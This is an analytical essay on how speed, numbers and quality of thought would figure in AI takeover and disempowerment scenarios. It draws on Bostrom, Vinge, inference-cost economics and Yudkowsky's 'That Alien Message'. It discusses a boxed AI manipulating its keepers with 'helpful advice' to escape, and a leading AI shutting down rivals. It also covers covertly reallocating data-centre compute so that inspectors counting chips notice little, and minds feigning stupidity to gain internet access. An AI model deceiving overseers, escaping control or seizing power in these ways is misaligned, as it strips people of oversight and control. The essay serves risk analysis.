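# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence as requirements of AI takeover and disempowerment scenarios

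## Three ways in which a mind can exceed the human one

Superintelligence usually means an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds at most kinds of thinking, whereas a chess program does so at only one. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced much of its present vocabulary. Two outcomes are of particular concern: takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive control against human wishes, and disempowerment, in which people lose effective influence over their future. A takeover always disempowers people, but they could also lose their influence gradually, without any seizure of power.

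A mind can surpass the human one in three largely unrelated ways. It can think faster, work as one of a very large number of minds, or think better. Accounts of AI takeover and disempowerment tend to give the AI "superintelligence" without specifying which of these advantages it has. An AI with one of them may fail at what an AI with another does easily, so a scenario that is plausible for the first may be unworkable for the second.

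In his third chapter, Bostrom calls these advantages speed, collective and quality superintelligence. He allows that the subject could be divided differently. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, explained the division in *Superintelligence 5* (2014) with the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do what a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. It could lack a minor human skill, such as dancing the mazurka, and still count. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the original does, run on hardware faster than neurons. Hardware leaves room for such a speedup, since a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor completes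 about two billion cycles in the same time.

Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes the passage in which Bostrom describes such a mind. At ten thousand times human speed the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. The arithmetic holds up, since four hours at that rate come to about four and a half years of work without sleep. At a million times, one working day holds a thousand years. To such a mind the world nearly stands still. A teacup takes a little under half a second to fall a metre, which at ten thousand times would feel like an hour and a quarter. (Bostrom has it falling for "several hours", which would need a very tall friend to drop it.)

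The emulation gains serial speed, which means it can quickly complete a chain of thought in which each step depends on the last. The teacup still falls at the same rate, because thinking faster does not reduce physical latency, the time that a process in the world takes. For this reason, Bostrom expects fast minds to do best with digital objects or very small tools. To a mind running at a million times human speed, a message sent at the speed of light to the far side of the Earth would seem to take about as long as the flight takes a human passenger.

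Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, considered this kind of mind two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people could not lock up a superhuman machine and safely use its answers. He compared the machine to a person under house arrest who has only a thin data line to masters who think a million times more slowly. Given some years of their own time, Vinge thought, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Five years of plotting would take less than three minutes of the masters' time. The argument works even if the prisoner is no cleverer than the jailers, but it requires the jailers to take the advice, and they read and act at their own pace.

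Vinge added that such a mind would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a single week as about nineteen thousand years. Bostrom has the same doubt about emulations, which might go mad or fall into a rut, but he thinks designers could avoid the problem in an artificial mind.

### Numbers

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing system. Firms, academic disciplines, countries and humanity as a whole are all collective intelligences of a kind, but none is a superintelligence, because Bostrom compares them with what exists today. Compared with the Pleistocene, when the population was at most a thousandth of its present size, humanity today might be close to qualifying. Increasing the present population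 by half or improving the format of conferences would not be enough. Bostrom's example of a sufficient change is MegaEarth, an imagined planet with our technology and a million times our population. If one person in every ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

Some of Grace's readers were not impressed by this. One reported a count, based on four lists of significant advances, in which advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The same reader guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, so total output had stayed flat. A physicist who had worked on graphene replied that the first people in a field do the easy experiments, and that each later one is harder. No one in the thread offered data that could distinguish between these explanations. Under either one, a million times as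 many people would make far fewer than a million times as many discoveries.

Adding more minds helps most with work that can be divided, done in parallel and recombined. Bostrom's examples are building a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants. Organisation also matters, and a group of AIs may have an advantage over a company because its members can be running copies of the same model, which need not have private ambitions or grievances for a competitor to exploit. Size and organisation do not make a group wise, however. Bostrom remarks that a vast and efficient workforce could invent nearly anything and still neglect a precaution on which its survival depended.

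Grace was inclined to think that a collective is only a means of being faster or better. She gave the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people at normal speed find it only a little sooner than one would. Members of a group also spend effort communicating, and the group can never complete a single piece of work as fast as a comparable fast mind. She therefore suggested that a comparable speed superintelligence can do whatever a collective can, at least as well. She doubted even the most obvious exception, a group whose members know different things and approach a problem differently, since one fast mind could try the various approaches in turn.

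### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking, so it can do what people in practice cannot. Bostrom admits that this notion is murky, since nobody has met a mind above the human range. He therefore explains it by comparing humans with other animals. Elephants and whales have larger brains than we do, and probably more raw computing power. Ants live in big, orderly societies, and people have spent years training chimpanzees and dolphins. Yet none of these animals has a complex language or plans far ahead, so the difference between them and us must lie more in how the human brain is built than in size, numbers or schooling. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people in intelligence as people are above those animals.

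He also argues from people who lack a particular ability. A person with congenital amusia cannot recognise a simple tune but is normal in most other ways, so a brain can evidently lack one talent and keep the rest. There may therefore be talents that every human brain lacks without anyone having noticed.

Vinge's essay asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would produce a single human insight in a thousand years of "doggy living." Vinge plainly thought it would not, although he allowed that the result might be different if the mind were rewired first. He called a human-equivalent mind that merely runs faster weakly superhuman, and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He complained that most speculation about superintelligence considered only the weak kind.

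The example of a very fast dog suggests that speed multiplies the abilities a mind already has but does not add ones it lacks. The implications for people are less clear, because a human mind can write things down, build instruments and learn new mathematics, none of which a dog can do. Nobody knows which problems, if any, are as far beyond a very fast human as algebra is beyond a very fast dog. Bostrom's candidates are problems with many interlocking parts, where one cannot check any part until the whole is in place. He thinks some scientific breakthroughs may be like this, as may some strategy and art. He doubts, for example, that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone.

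### What a mind can do, and what it can build

The direct reach of a form of superintelligence is what it can do itself, and its indirect reach is what it can do by first building another form. Bostrom does not rank the three forms by direct reach, because too much depends on how fast the speed superintelligence is, how large the collective is and how much better the quality superintelligence thinks. Other things being equal, speed superintelligence is suited to tasks with long chains of dependent steps, and collective superintelligence to tasks that can be divided or that need a mixture of skills. He considers quality superintelligence the most capable form "in some vague sense", since it would solve problems that the others could not solve directly.

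*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an overview of that field, criticizes Bostrom for seeming to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, as though all intelligent agents could be ranked. This is not true of his third chapter. The criticism is fairer to some of his diagrams, which show ability as a single line, though he explains in a note that this is for simplicity.

Bostrom considers the three forms equal in their indirect reach, however, because each could create the other two given enough time. A fast mind could spend what it experiences as centuries designing a better one. A large population could do the same through ordinary research, and a better mind could devise faster hardware or organise many copies of itself.

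Bostrom may well be right that the three forms have equal indirect reach, since each could eventually build the others, but this doesn't settle what an AI needs at a given moment. He puts present-day humanity in the same class, assuming we eventually build some form of superintelligence, so equal indirect reach can hardly tell us whether a particular AI could seize power next month. He also notes that any of the three forms could carry out any computation, but so could an average person with unlimited scrap paper and time. He says what matters is what a system can achieve with finite memory and in reasonable time, and the same applies to indirect reach. To build another form, an AI needs time, compute (how much depends on the form), and freedom from interference by its owners or anyone else who could stop it. Bostrom adds that any of the forms could build the others sooner than we could build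 the first, but that may still be too late.

How much time an AI has to develop a form of superintelligence it lacks depends partly on its competitors. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete domination of the world. In one of his examples, a project needs a year to take its AI from human level to strong superintelligence, and a rival follows six months behind. Progress is moderate for the first nine months and explosive for the last three. When the leader finishes, the rival is still three months short of the explosive stage, and the leader can use that time to shut it down. In the six technology races he tabulates, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, the runner-up arrived between one month and five years after the winner. An AI that already has the form of superintelligence it needs can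 act within a lead of that size, but the lead may be gone if the AI must first spend two years building that form.

### The removal test

The removal test identifies which advantages a scenario depends on. It involves reducing one of the AI's advantages to the human level, leaving the others unchanged, and checking which steps of the scenario, if any, then fail. A capability is a prerequisite if the scenario cannot run as described without it. Depending on the advantage, the human level means a human pace of thought, a handful of copies, or the reasoning of a good human expert. The AI cannot be assumed to rebuild the advantage it lost. If the scenario gives it the time and means to do so, the rebuilding counts as another step that can fail.

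Suppose an AI learns at ten in the evening that a jeweller will send a necklace abroad at six the next morning, and its human accomplices want a burglary plan before then. The AI must first go through 2,000 hours of camera recordings to learn the guards' habits. Then it must make the plan, which would take a good human planner forty hours and in which each step depends on the one before. The AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, can run a thousand copies of itself and reasons better than any burglar who ever lived.

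Without the copies, little changes, because one fast mind gets through the recordings in two hours and the plan in under three minutes. Without the speed, a thousand copies can still divide up the recordings and finish them in two hours, but the planning takes forty hours because each step depends on the one before, and by then the necklace is abroad. Without the quality, a fast planner of ordinary talent does well enough if the alarm is ordinary, but the plan fails if defeating the alarm takes an idea that no expert would have. Speed is therefore the only prerequisite when the alarm is ordinary, and quality becomes a second one when it is not.

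The answer changes if the deadline is a week. Forty hours of planning then fit comfortably at a human pace, and the 2,000 hours of recordings become the hard part. Either speed or numbers is enough to get through them, so the AI still succeeds if it loses only one of these advantages. It fails if it loses both, because five viewers watching day and night at human pace would get through only 840 hours in the week. Anyone who removes the advantages only one at a time will therefore conclude that the AI needs neither, when it needs at least one, so the advantages also have to be removed in pairs.

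The size of each advantage also matters. A good enough mind might work out in an hour what takes a human planner forty, and could then plan even the one-night burglary without extra speed. Bostrom is reluctant to rank the three forms for the same reason. Some steps also take just as long even with all three advantages. If the plan depends on a guard who finishes his round at four, the accomplices have to wait until four.

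### Where one mind ends

The main objection to this division is that the line between one mind and a group is arbitrary. Bostrom concedes much of this. He says that a sufficiently integrated collective becomes a single large mind, and possibly a quality superintelligence. Even a small, isolated band of hunters may owe its language and tools to a much larger population, including people long dead. He also notes that speed and quality are hard to separate in an AI that does not imitate the brain. Vinge considered such blurred boundaries an essential feature of strong superhumanity. Pieces of a self might copy themselves and merge, and self-awareness might grow or shrink to suit the problem, so it is not obvious how one would count such minds.

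*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that beats large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do. The paper explicitly sets the bar this high to avoid having to distinguish individuals from collectives. To illustrate the bar, it adds that the system should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and should be faster than they are, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as a median person at most cognitive tasks, so a system that only equalled human experts across the board would fall between AGI and ASI.

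Genewein and colleagues limit the experts to technology from 2010. Otherwise the experts could build an ASI and have it solve the problem, and no machine could ever be said to beat them. In Bostrom's terms, the definition works only if it excludes the experts' indirect reach.

A single bar for every form of superintelligence is convenient for forecasting capabilities, because it applies whichever route AI takes to reach it. But a system can fall far below the bar and still be dangerous. Suppose the bar is to match in one year the work of thirty thousand experts over ten years. The experts would put in 300,000 person-years of thought. A single mind of human quality running at a thousand times human speed would put in a thousand, a third of one per cent of that total. That mind, with no other advantage, could still have planned the theft of the necklace.

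The same report lists six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow as computers improve. Genewein and colleagues do not sort them by Bostrom's forms, so the last column adds that classification.

| Advantage | What it allows | What it chiefly adds to |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | More steps in succession, or more at the same time | Speed or numbers |
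| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more in view than a person can | Quality, perhaps |
| Substrate independence | Moving to another computer, possibly while running | None of the three |
| Lossless replication | Copying, pausing and restoring a system together with its memories | Numbers |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Passing on directly what one copy has learned | Numbers |

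People can hold only four or five items in mind at once, and Bostrom thinks that a mind with more room might grasp at a glance what we have to work out laboriously. Substrate independence isn't part of any of his three forms of superintelligence, but it would matter in a takeover because an AI that can move to another machine is harder to switch off, even if it is slow or unintelligent.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers on another Google team, challenge the distinction between one mind and many. They call the picture of a single titanic mind that improves itself without limit "almost certainly wrong". They argue that advanced intelligence will be plural and social because intelligence always has been. In their account, primates grew cleverer as their groups grew larger, language let knowledge accumulate over generations,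 and writing and law moved some of the thinking into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and the system was in effect more intelligent than he was. They therefore find it unclear what "human scale" means.

They find the same thing inside single models. In an earlier study, two of them and their co-authors examined DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, models that reason at length before they answer, and found that longer thinking alone did not explain the gains. The models produced something like a debate, in which different perspectives questioned and corrected one another. Accuracy on hard problems rose when the researchers primed and amplified this debate, so they call the link causal. The behavior emerged from training that rewarded only correct answers.

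That is good evidence about how some models reason. It is weaker evidence that nothing like a single dominant mind can arise, a claim for which Evans and colleagues rely mostly on the analogy with earlier transitions. Speed and numbers also remain different. A debate inside one chain of thought is generated one line after another, so spreading it over a thousand machines would not finish it a thousand times sooner. For the removal test, it counts as a single thinker, whatever its internal reasoning resembles. The test depends on how many streams of work can run at once, and how fast and how good each of them is, rather than on the number of minds.

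The merger lets Evans and colleagues discuss the rules and institutions under which billions of people and AI agents would deal with one another, a subject that writers about a lone superintelligence neglect. They want AI systems with different values to audit each other, as courts and legislatures do, and they warn that policies against a single great mind may be aimed at something that will never exist. But such checks work only between parties who differ. A population of copies with one set of goals also has many members, and they may cooperate as smoothly as the loyal parts of Bostrom's AI. The term "social intelligence" covers both kinds of group, so it doesn't indicate whether the members would ever oppose one another.

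## One data centre used for speed, for copies or for better answers

An AI data centre is a building full of specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models. The same chips can make an AI faster, run more copies of it or improve its answers, but these uses require different amounts of resources and take different amounts of time to switch to. Both differences depend on how a language model produces text.

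### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. The model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training. To produce one token, a chip fetches the parameters from its memory and does about two arithmetic operations with each. The chip then adds the token to the text and repeats the process, because each token depends on the ones before it. A reply of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 passes through the model, one after the other.

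Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how long these passes take. For a model on a single chip,

time per token = max(p·M / B, 2·M·b / C)

where M is the number of parameters, p the bytes that each one takes up, B the bytes per second that the chip can fetch from memory, C its arithmetic operations per second, and b the number of users it serves at once. The chip fetches and calculates at the same time, so only the slower of the two counts.

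An H100, the Nvidia chip that Erdil uses for most examples, fetches 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so it takes 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters of a model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each. At this precision the chip can do two quadrillion operations a second, so the arithmetic for one user takes 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the part of the chip that does the arithmetic would be idle more than 99% of the time.

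Batching addresses this by using each parameter for many users' tokens once the chip has read it from memory. About 300 users can share each read and still get their tokens after 21 milliseconds. At Erdil's rental price of two dollars an hour, a million tokens would ideally cost a lone user almost twelve dollars and a member of a full batch about four cents. Beyond 300 users, the arithmetic takes longer than the memory reads, so each additional user delays the others without lowering the cost per token. The same calculation applies whether the 300 users are customers or copies of one AI working on a plan.

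Batching helps less when each user has a long history. For every token, the chip must also fetch a stored record of that user's conversation, which other users can't share. In Erdil's example of Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion parameters, the record of a 100,000-token conversation takes up 36 gigabytes and the model takes up 244. With more than seven such users, the records take longer to fetch than the parameters do, and fetching them costs about six dollars per million tokens. Copies that remember a long job are therefore much more expensive than copies that answer short questions. Newer designs reduce the difference by compressing the record, and DeepSeek-V3's is about a sixth of the size.

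### Why one fast stream wastes capacity

An owner who wants tokens sooner can split the model among several chips, so that each fetches only its share. But the chips must combine their partial results about four times in every layer, and a model of this size has some 80 layers, so each token requires about 320 exchanges. Erdil estimates that each exchange has a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds, which adds up to more than two milliseconds per token. Even if memory access and arithmetic took no time, the model could make at most about 460 passes a second.

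The delay also grows with the number of chips, so beyond a certain point adding chips slows the model down. Doubling memory speed shortens the time per token by at most 20%. Groq's chips for running models have up to 24 times the memory speed of Nvidia's H100, but its service was only two or three times as fast as the best one on Nvidia hardware.

Speculative decoding partly gets around the need to generate tokens one after another. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them all in a single pass and keeps those that come before the first rejection. The rejection rule ensures that the text has the same statistical properties as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil estimates that this roughly doubles the speed of a model with 405 billion parameters for a slightly higher cost per token. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter model has a maximum speed of 189 tokens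 a second, reached on 24 H100s. GPT-4's maximum, based on an outside account of its design, is 106 tokens a second, reached on 460 chips all serving one user.

A fast service is wasteful because the data that chips exchange grows with the batch. It has to keep its batches small, so each read from memory serves fewer users. Erdil shows that if the links between chips could carry unlimited data, the fastest possible service would cost only about three times as much per token as the arithmetic alone. With real links, the multiple is much larger.

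### Many copies or fewer fast ones

A short formula gives the exchange rate between copies and speed. Let T be the tokens per second that a fleet of chips produces in large batches, and r the tokens per second of a worker at human pace. Each copy runs at s times that pace, and e(s) is the share of T that the fleet keeps at that speed. The number of copies is then

N(s) = e(s)·T / (r·s)

Suppose that T is 100 million and r is 10. At human pace, e is 1, meaning no work is lost, and the fleet runs ten million copies. At fifty times human pace, e is 0.2 and the fleet runs 40,000 copies, which together do as much thinking as two million human-paced workers. The owner therefore loses four fifths of the work but gets the rest fifty times sooner. That loss is worth accepting for the burglary plan, because a single copy would finish the forty hours of planning in 48 minutes.

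These inputs are illustrative, and r is the softest of them. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or a little over three tokens a second, and nobody has measured silent thought in tokens. An r of 3.3 would triple the ten million. (Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, arrives at several hundred million copies by starting from the compute that trains a model.)

The formula does not hold at arbitrarily high speeds, so a fleet that can run ten million minds at human pace cannot run one mind ten million times as fast. Bostrom's emulation at ten thousand times human pace would correspond to 100,000 tokens a second, or ten microseconds per token. On Erdil's hardware, that is enough time for one exchange between chips, but the 70-billion-parameter model needs 320 exchanges per token.

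### The sum with published figures

Companies seldom publish how many tokens their data centres produce, but in 2025 NVIDIA published an estimate for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips running gpt-oss-120b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. It expected the rack to produce 1.5 million tokens a second, enough for about 50,000 users at 30 tokens a second each. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 such chips, or about 1,390 racks, would produce about two billion tokens a second. If a leading model needs twenty times as much hardware per token, which is a guess, the data centre would produce about 100 million tokens a second, the value of T in the example.

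Speeds and prices are easier to find. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from a company that routes requests to AI models, lists OpenAI's Astra at 47 tokens a second, almost five times the assumed human pace. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a million output tokens cost $50, and a Fast mode doubles the price. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* promises up to 2.5 times the usual speed for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that an Ultrafast mode runs Astra at up to eight times its Standard speed on Blackwell chips. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol also has an Ultrafast mode, which is up to eight times as fast and costs six times as much, according to IT之家's *OpenAI推出GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast版* (2026), a Chinese news report.

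If price were proportional to chip time, a token that costs six times as much would take six times the chip time, and e would be one sixth. The table applies this assumption to the 100,000 chips. The Fast row takes its speed multiple from GPT-5.6 Sol, and the Ultrafast row takes its price multiple from GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Mode | Tokens per second | Multiple of human pace | Share of throughput kept | Streams at once | Equivalent in human-paced workers |
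|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47 | 4.7 | 1 | 2.1 million | 10 million |
| Fast | 118 | 12 | 1/2 | 430,000 | 5 million |
| Ultrafast | 376 | 38 | 1/6 | 44,000 | 1.7 million |

The last row is close to the invented example partly by luck, because prices also reflect profit margins and what customers will pay. Anthropic launched a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. On the newer Fable 5.2, the same speedup costs twice the standard price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The first price makes e a sixth and the second makes it a half, so the figures for streams could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

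Customers want the speed. Erdil found that the services on offer in 2024 made most sense if buyers valued a token about eight times as much when it was delivered twice as fast. To such buyers, eight times the speed is well worth six times the price. By 13 November 2026, demand for Ultrafast far exceeded capacity and customers faced usage limits, according to the Sina Finance (新浪财经) bulletin *Cerebras首席执行官：公司难以满足OpenAI Ultrafast容量要求* (2026).

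Part of Ultrafast runs on Cerebras chips, which are the size of a dinner plate and keep the model's parameters in memory on the chip itself, so data has less far to travel. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced up to 750 tokens a second for GPT-5.6 Sol on these chips, 14 times the Standard speed and 75 times the assumed human pace. The gain on Nvidia's chips was eightfold, but the multiples are of little use for comparing the two kinds of chip, because the models differ and each multiple is measured against a Standard mode that OpenAI can tune for low cost. Ordinary chips have also improved since Erdil's estimates. Erdil assumed closely linked groups of eight chips, while a Blackwell rack links 72, which probably removes some of the slowest exchanges.

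### Two ways to buy quality

The obvious way to get better answers is to train a better model, which takes a great deal of compute before the model answers anything. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. Meanwhile, better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year.

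If each chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations occupies all 100,000 chips for twelve days. A real project takes months, because it also involves trial runs, data and testing. In those twelve days the data centre could instead have run ten million human-paced copies, which would have done more than 300,000 years of thinking. If the better model is also larger, it continues to need more computation after training. By Erdil's rule of thumb, a model's speed falls with the square root of its size, so a model with four times the parameters runs at half the speed. It also needs four times the arithmetic per token. Many recent models reduce these effects by using only some of their parameters for each token.

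The other way to get better answers is to use more computation on each one. A model can reason at length before it replies, but this takes time because it generates the reasoning token by token. At Astra's Standard speed, 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about eighteen minutes, and in Ultrafast mode they take a little over two. A faster model can therefore do more reasoning before a deadline, which can improve its answer.

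Copies of a model can also make many attempts at a problem at once, which takes no extra time. In the table, one Ultrafast stream uses as much hardware as 48 Standard ones. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of solving the problem, 48 attempts have a 91% chance of producing at least one success. Someone or something must then recognise the right answer, which is easy if the answer is a program with a reliable test and much harder if it is a plan that will only ever run once. Extra attempts make the model more likely to produce the best work it is capable of, but they don't help with problems it has no chance of solving.

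Quality bought in this way soon gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues cite two estimates of how fast the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen since 2023, one of five to ten times a year and the other of thirteen times. Competition between sellers accounts for some of that, so they assume that the cost of the underlying compute falls fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of compute today would take about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices can also drop abruptly. GPT-6.1 Sol offers roughly Astra's performance at a fifth of its price, according to AI Watch's Japanese report *OpenAI、Astra並み性能を5分の1の価格で実現した「GPT-6.1 Sol」をリリース* (2026).

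### What longer tasks cost

The falling price of a fixed ability doesn't show what the newest abilities cost. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, using a chart from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. METR measures a task's length by the time a human professional needs for it, and a model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the length to get an hourly wage for the AI, which can be compared with a human's.

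At their cheapest, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4 and Sonnet 3.5) and $40 an hour (o3), against $120 for a human software engineer. But each model became much more expensive near the limit of what it could do. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and had an even chance of failing. For a human, an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task.

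Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord considers this moderate evidence that the progress METR measures comes partly from spending that cannot keep growing at the same rate. The correlation is weak and based on a handful of models. METR also estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from the price of an older one, and Ord suspects these estimates were several times too high.

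No equivalent hourly wage exists for the models of late 2026, but their token prices give some idea of the cost. An Astra stream that writes without pause for an hour at Standard speed produces about 170,000 tokens, which cost $8.50. Output tokens cost $40 per million for Fable 5.2, down from $50 for its predecessor, and $10 per million for GPT-6.1 Sol. If an agent rereads 100,000 tokens of stored history at each of a hundred steps, that adds $10 at Astra's reduced rate for text it has already processed. These prices aren't equivalent to Ord's hourly figures, because an agent may do a week of human work in an hour, or fail at a task that would take a person ten minutes.

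Ord's finding is compatible with falling prices. If prices keep falling five- to thirteenfold a year, GPT-5's two-hour task, which cost about $240, would cost between $18 and $48 a year later. But by then AIs would be able to do longer tasks, and the longest of those would be the expensive ones. A takeover that requires an AI to work at the limit of its ability would therefore need far more chips than one would estimate from the price of ordinary work, at least in the first year or two.

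### Chips, electricity and money

If each rack draws 120 kilowatts, which is typical for this type, the 100,000 chips need about 170 megawatts before cooling. The table divides the fleet among its possible uses. It prices the training run using Erdil's figure of two dollars per chip-hour, which is probably low for newer chips.

| Use | Chips | Electricity | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Standard stream | 1/20 | 80 watts | $8.50 an hour |
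| One Ultrafast stream | 2.3 | 3.8 kilowatts | $410 an hour |
| 48 attempts at one problem | 2.3 | 3.8 kilowatts | $410 an hour |
| A training run of 10^26 operations | 100,000 for twelve days | 46 gigawatt-hours | $56 million |

The Ultrafast stream's figure is 48 times the Standard one in every column, because its share of the chips was calculated from the price multiple. It does eight times as much thinking, so the same amount of thinking takes six times as many chips. At Standard speed, a human-paced worker uses about 17 watts, slightly less than a human brain, though that figure depends heavily on the guess about leading models. Large teams also need little hardware. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, and a thousand Standard streams would fit on 47 chips, less than one rack.

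Speed, the number of copies and the amount of reasoning can all change within hours on chips already in place. A customer can change the speed of a single request with one setting, which according to Anthropic's *Fast mode* does not affect the model's intelligence or capabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a command that changes the speed from the next turn, and a separate setting for how much effort the model makes. Fast mode draws on capacity that the company has set aside, and a session that runs out of it drops back to standard speed. To change the balance across the whole data centre, the owner has to reload the model with a different division among the chips, which should take hours at most. An inspector who counted chips or megawatts before and after would see little difference.

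New hardware takes far longer. OpenAI agreed to pay Cerebras more than $10 billion for 750 megawatts of fast computing, the last of which is due in 2028, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI's $10B Cerebras Deal Promises 15x Faster AI Speed* (2026).

The removal test has to allow for these differences. Suppose that at ten in the evening the burglar AI controls the whole data centre, but all its copies run at human speed. It could reconfigure a few racks by midnight and have the forty-hour plan soon after one in the morning. If it lacks the idea that defeats the alarm, it can make thousands of attempts overnight, and one may succeed if the model can produce the idea. Otherwise it needs a better model, and even the twelve-day training run would finish more than eleven days after the necklace had left the country.

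## Fast thought and slow experiments: "That Alien Message" and the laboratory

The owner of a data centre can speed up an AI's thinking within hours, but few plans consist only of thinking. An AI that designs a new molecule must wait for somebody to make and test it, and faster thinking does not speed up the chemistry. The value of speed in a takeover therefore depends on how much of the plan is thinking rather than waiting.

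Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made the best-known case for the power of fast thought in a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). The story is an allegory in which people represent an AI and aliens represent humanity.

### A message in the stars

In the story, gene selection has raised the average IQ to 140, and one person in a thousand has the ability of an Einstein. One night, stars across the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, one each second, always by a factor of 256. The changes stop after a month and a half, when there have been about four million. The sequence describes a grid of 512 columns and 256 rows, and almost everyone capable of analysing it does so. After ten years two theories remain, one that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space and the other that it encodes a pattern that develops by simple rules.

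Then a second grid arrives, which fits the theory of five dimensions if the objects have moved a little. A third grid, ten years later, shows how the objects' motion changes, and the fifth grid looks almost exactly as the physicists predicted. Millennia later, the images show creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach their audience the word "rock". The people conclude that they live in a simulation on the creatures' computer, and that the creatures are not very bright.

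The aliens take another million years to explain how to reply. By then most people are in frozen storage, and nine geniuses at a time keep watch. They pretend to be stupid and talk the aliens into giving them internet access. They break into servers, read the aliens' physics papers and, in about a century, solve the alien version of protein folding. They send orders to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting alien to mix vials that arrive in the post. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better ones. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people.

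### Which advantage wins

By those figures, the people are about sixty billion times as fast as the aliens. The ten years between images last five thousandths of a second for the aliens, so they are probably just playing a video.

In the story, the people spend decades on the physics and about a century on the proteins, perhaps 130 years in all, but only three days pass for the aliens. If the people worked at the aliens' pace and kept their other advantages, the plan would take that long for the aliens too, giving them plenty of time to notice. At fifty times the aliens' pace, it would take two years and seven months.

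The number of people matters much less at the story's speed, which is sixty billion times the aliens' pace. Suppose that 100,000 researchers needed thirty years to decode the images. Nine people working in relays would need a third of a million years, which is under three minutes of the aliens' time. But if the nine were only fifty times faster than the aliens, they would need almost 6,700 years of the aliens' time. A speed advantage can replace a civilisation only if it is enormous, and a factor of sixty billion is far beyond any machine on sale. If human thought runs at ten tokens a second, a language model that fast would have to produce each token in the time light takes to travel half a millimetre.

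The people in the story may not need their raised intelligence at all. Yudkowsky thinks our own civilisation would work out the physics if it had ten years for each image. It is less certain that speed alone would let them persuade the aliens, because the story makes the aliens dim as well as slow. Aliens as intelligent as the people might refuse them internet access, even though the people have more than three million years to prepare for the conversation.

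Yudkowsky's main point, however, is about quality: he wants to show how much a mind could learn from very little evidence. Nobody can describe such a mind from the inside, so he substitutes a whole civilisation with centuries to think. In theory, each new bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, measured by their probability. Four million bits could therefore rule out a great many possibilities, and even Einstein came nowhere near that limit. Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

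Considering a theory is much easier than knowing that it is true. Genewein and colleagues ask what a modern AI model would achieve if its training text contained only pre-Newtonian science. They think it very unlikely that the model would reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as calculus and universal gravitation. Their example concerns today's kind of model, so it doesn't refute a claim about an ideal reasoner. But the people in Yudkowsky's story also need more than the pictures, since they develop nanotechnology only after reading about the aliens' experiments.

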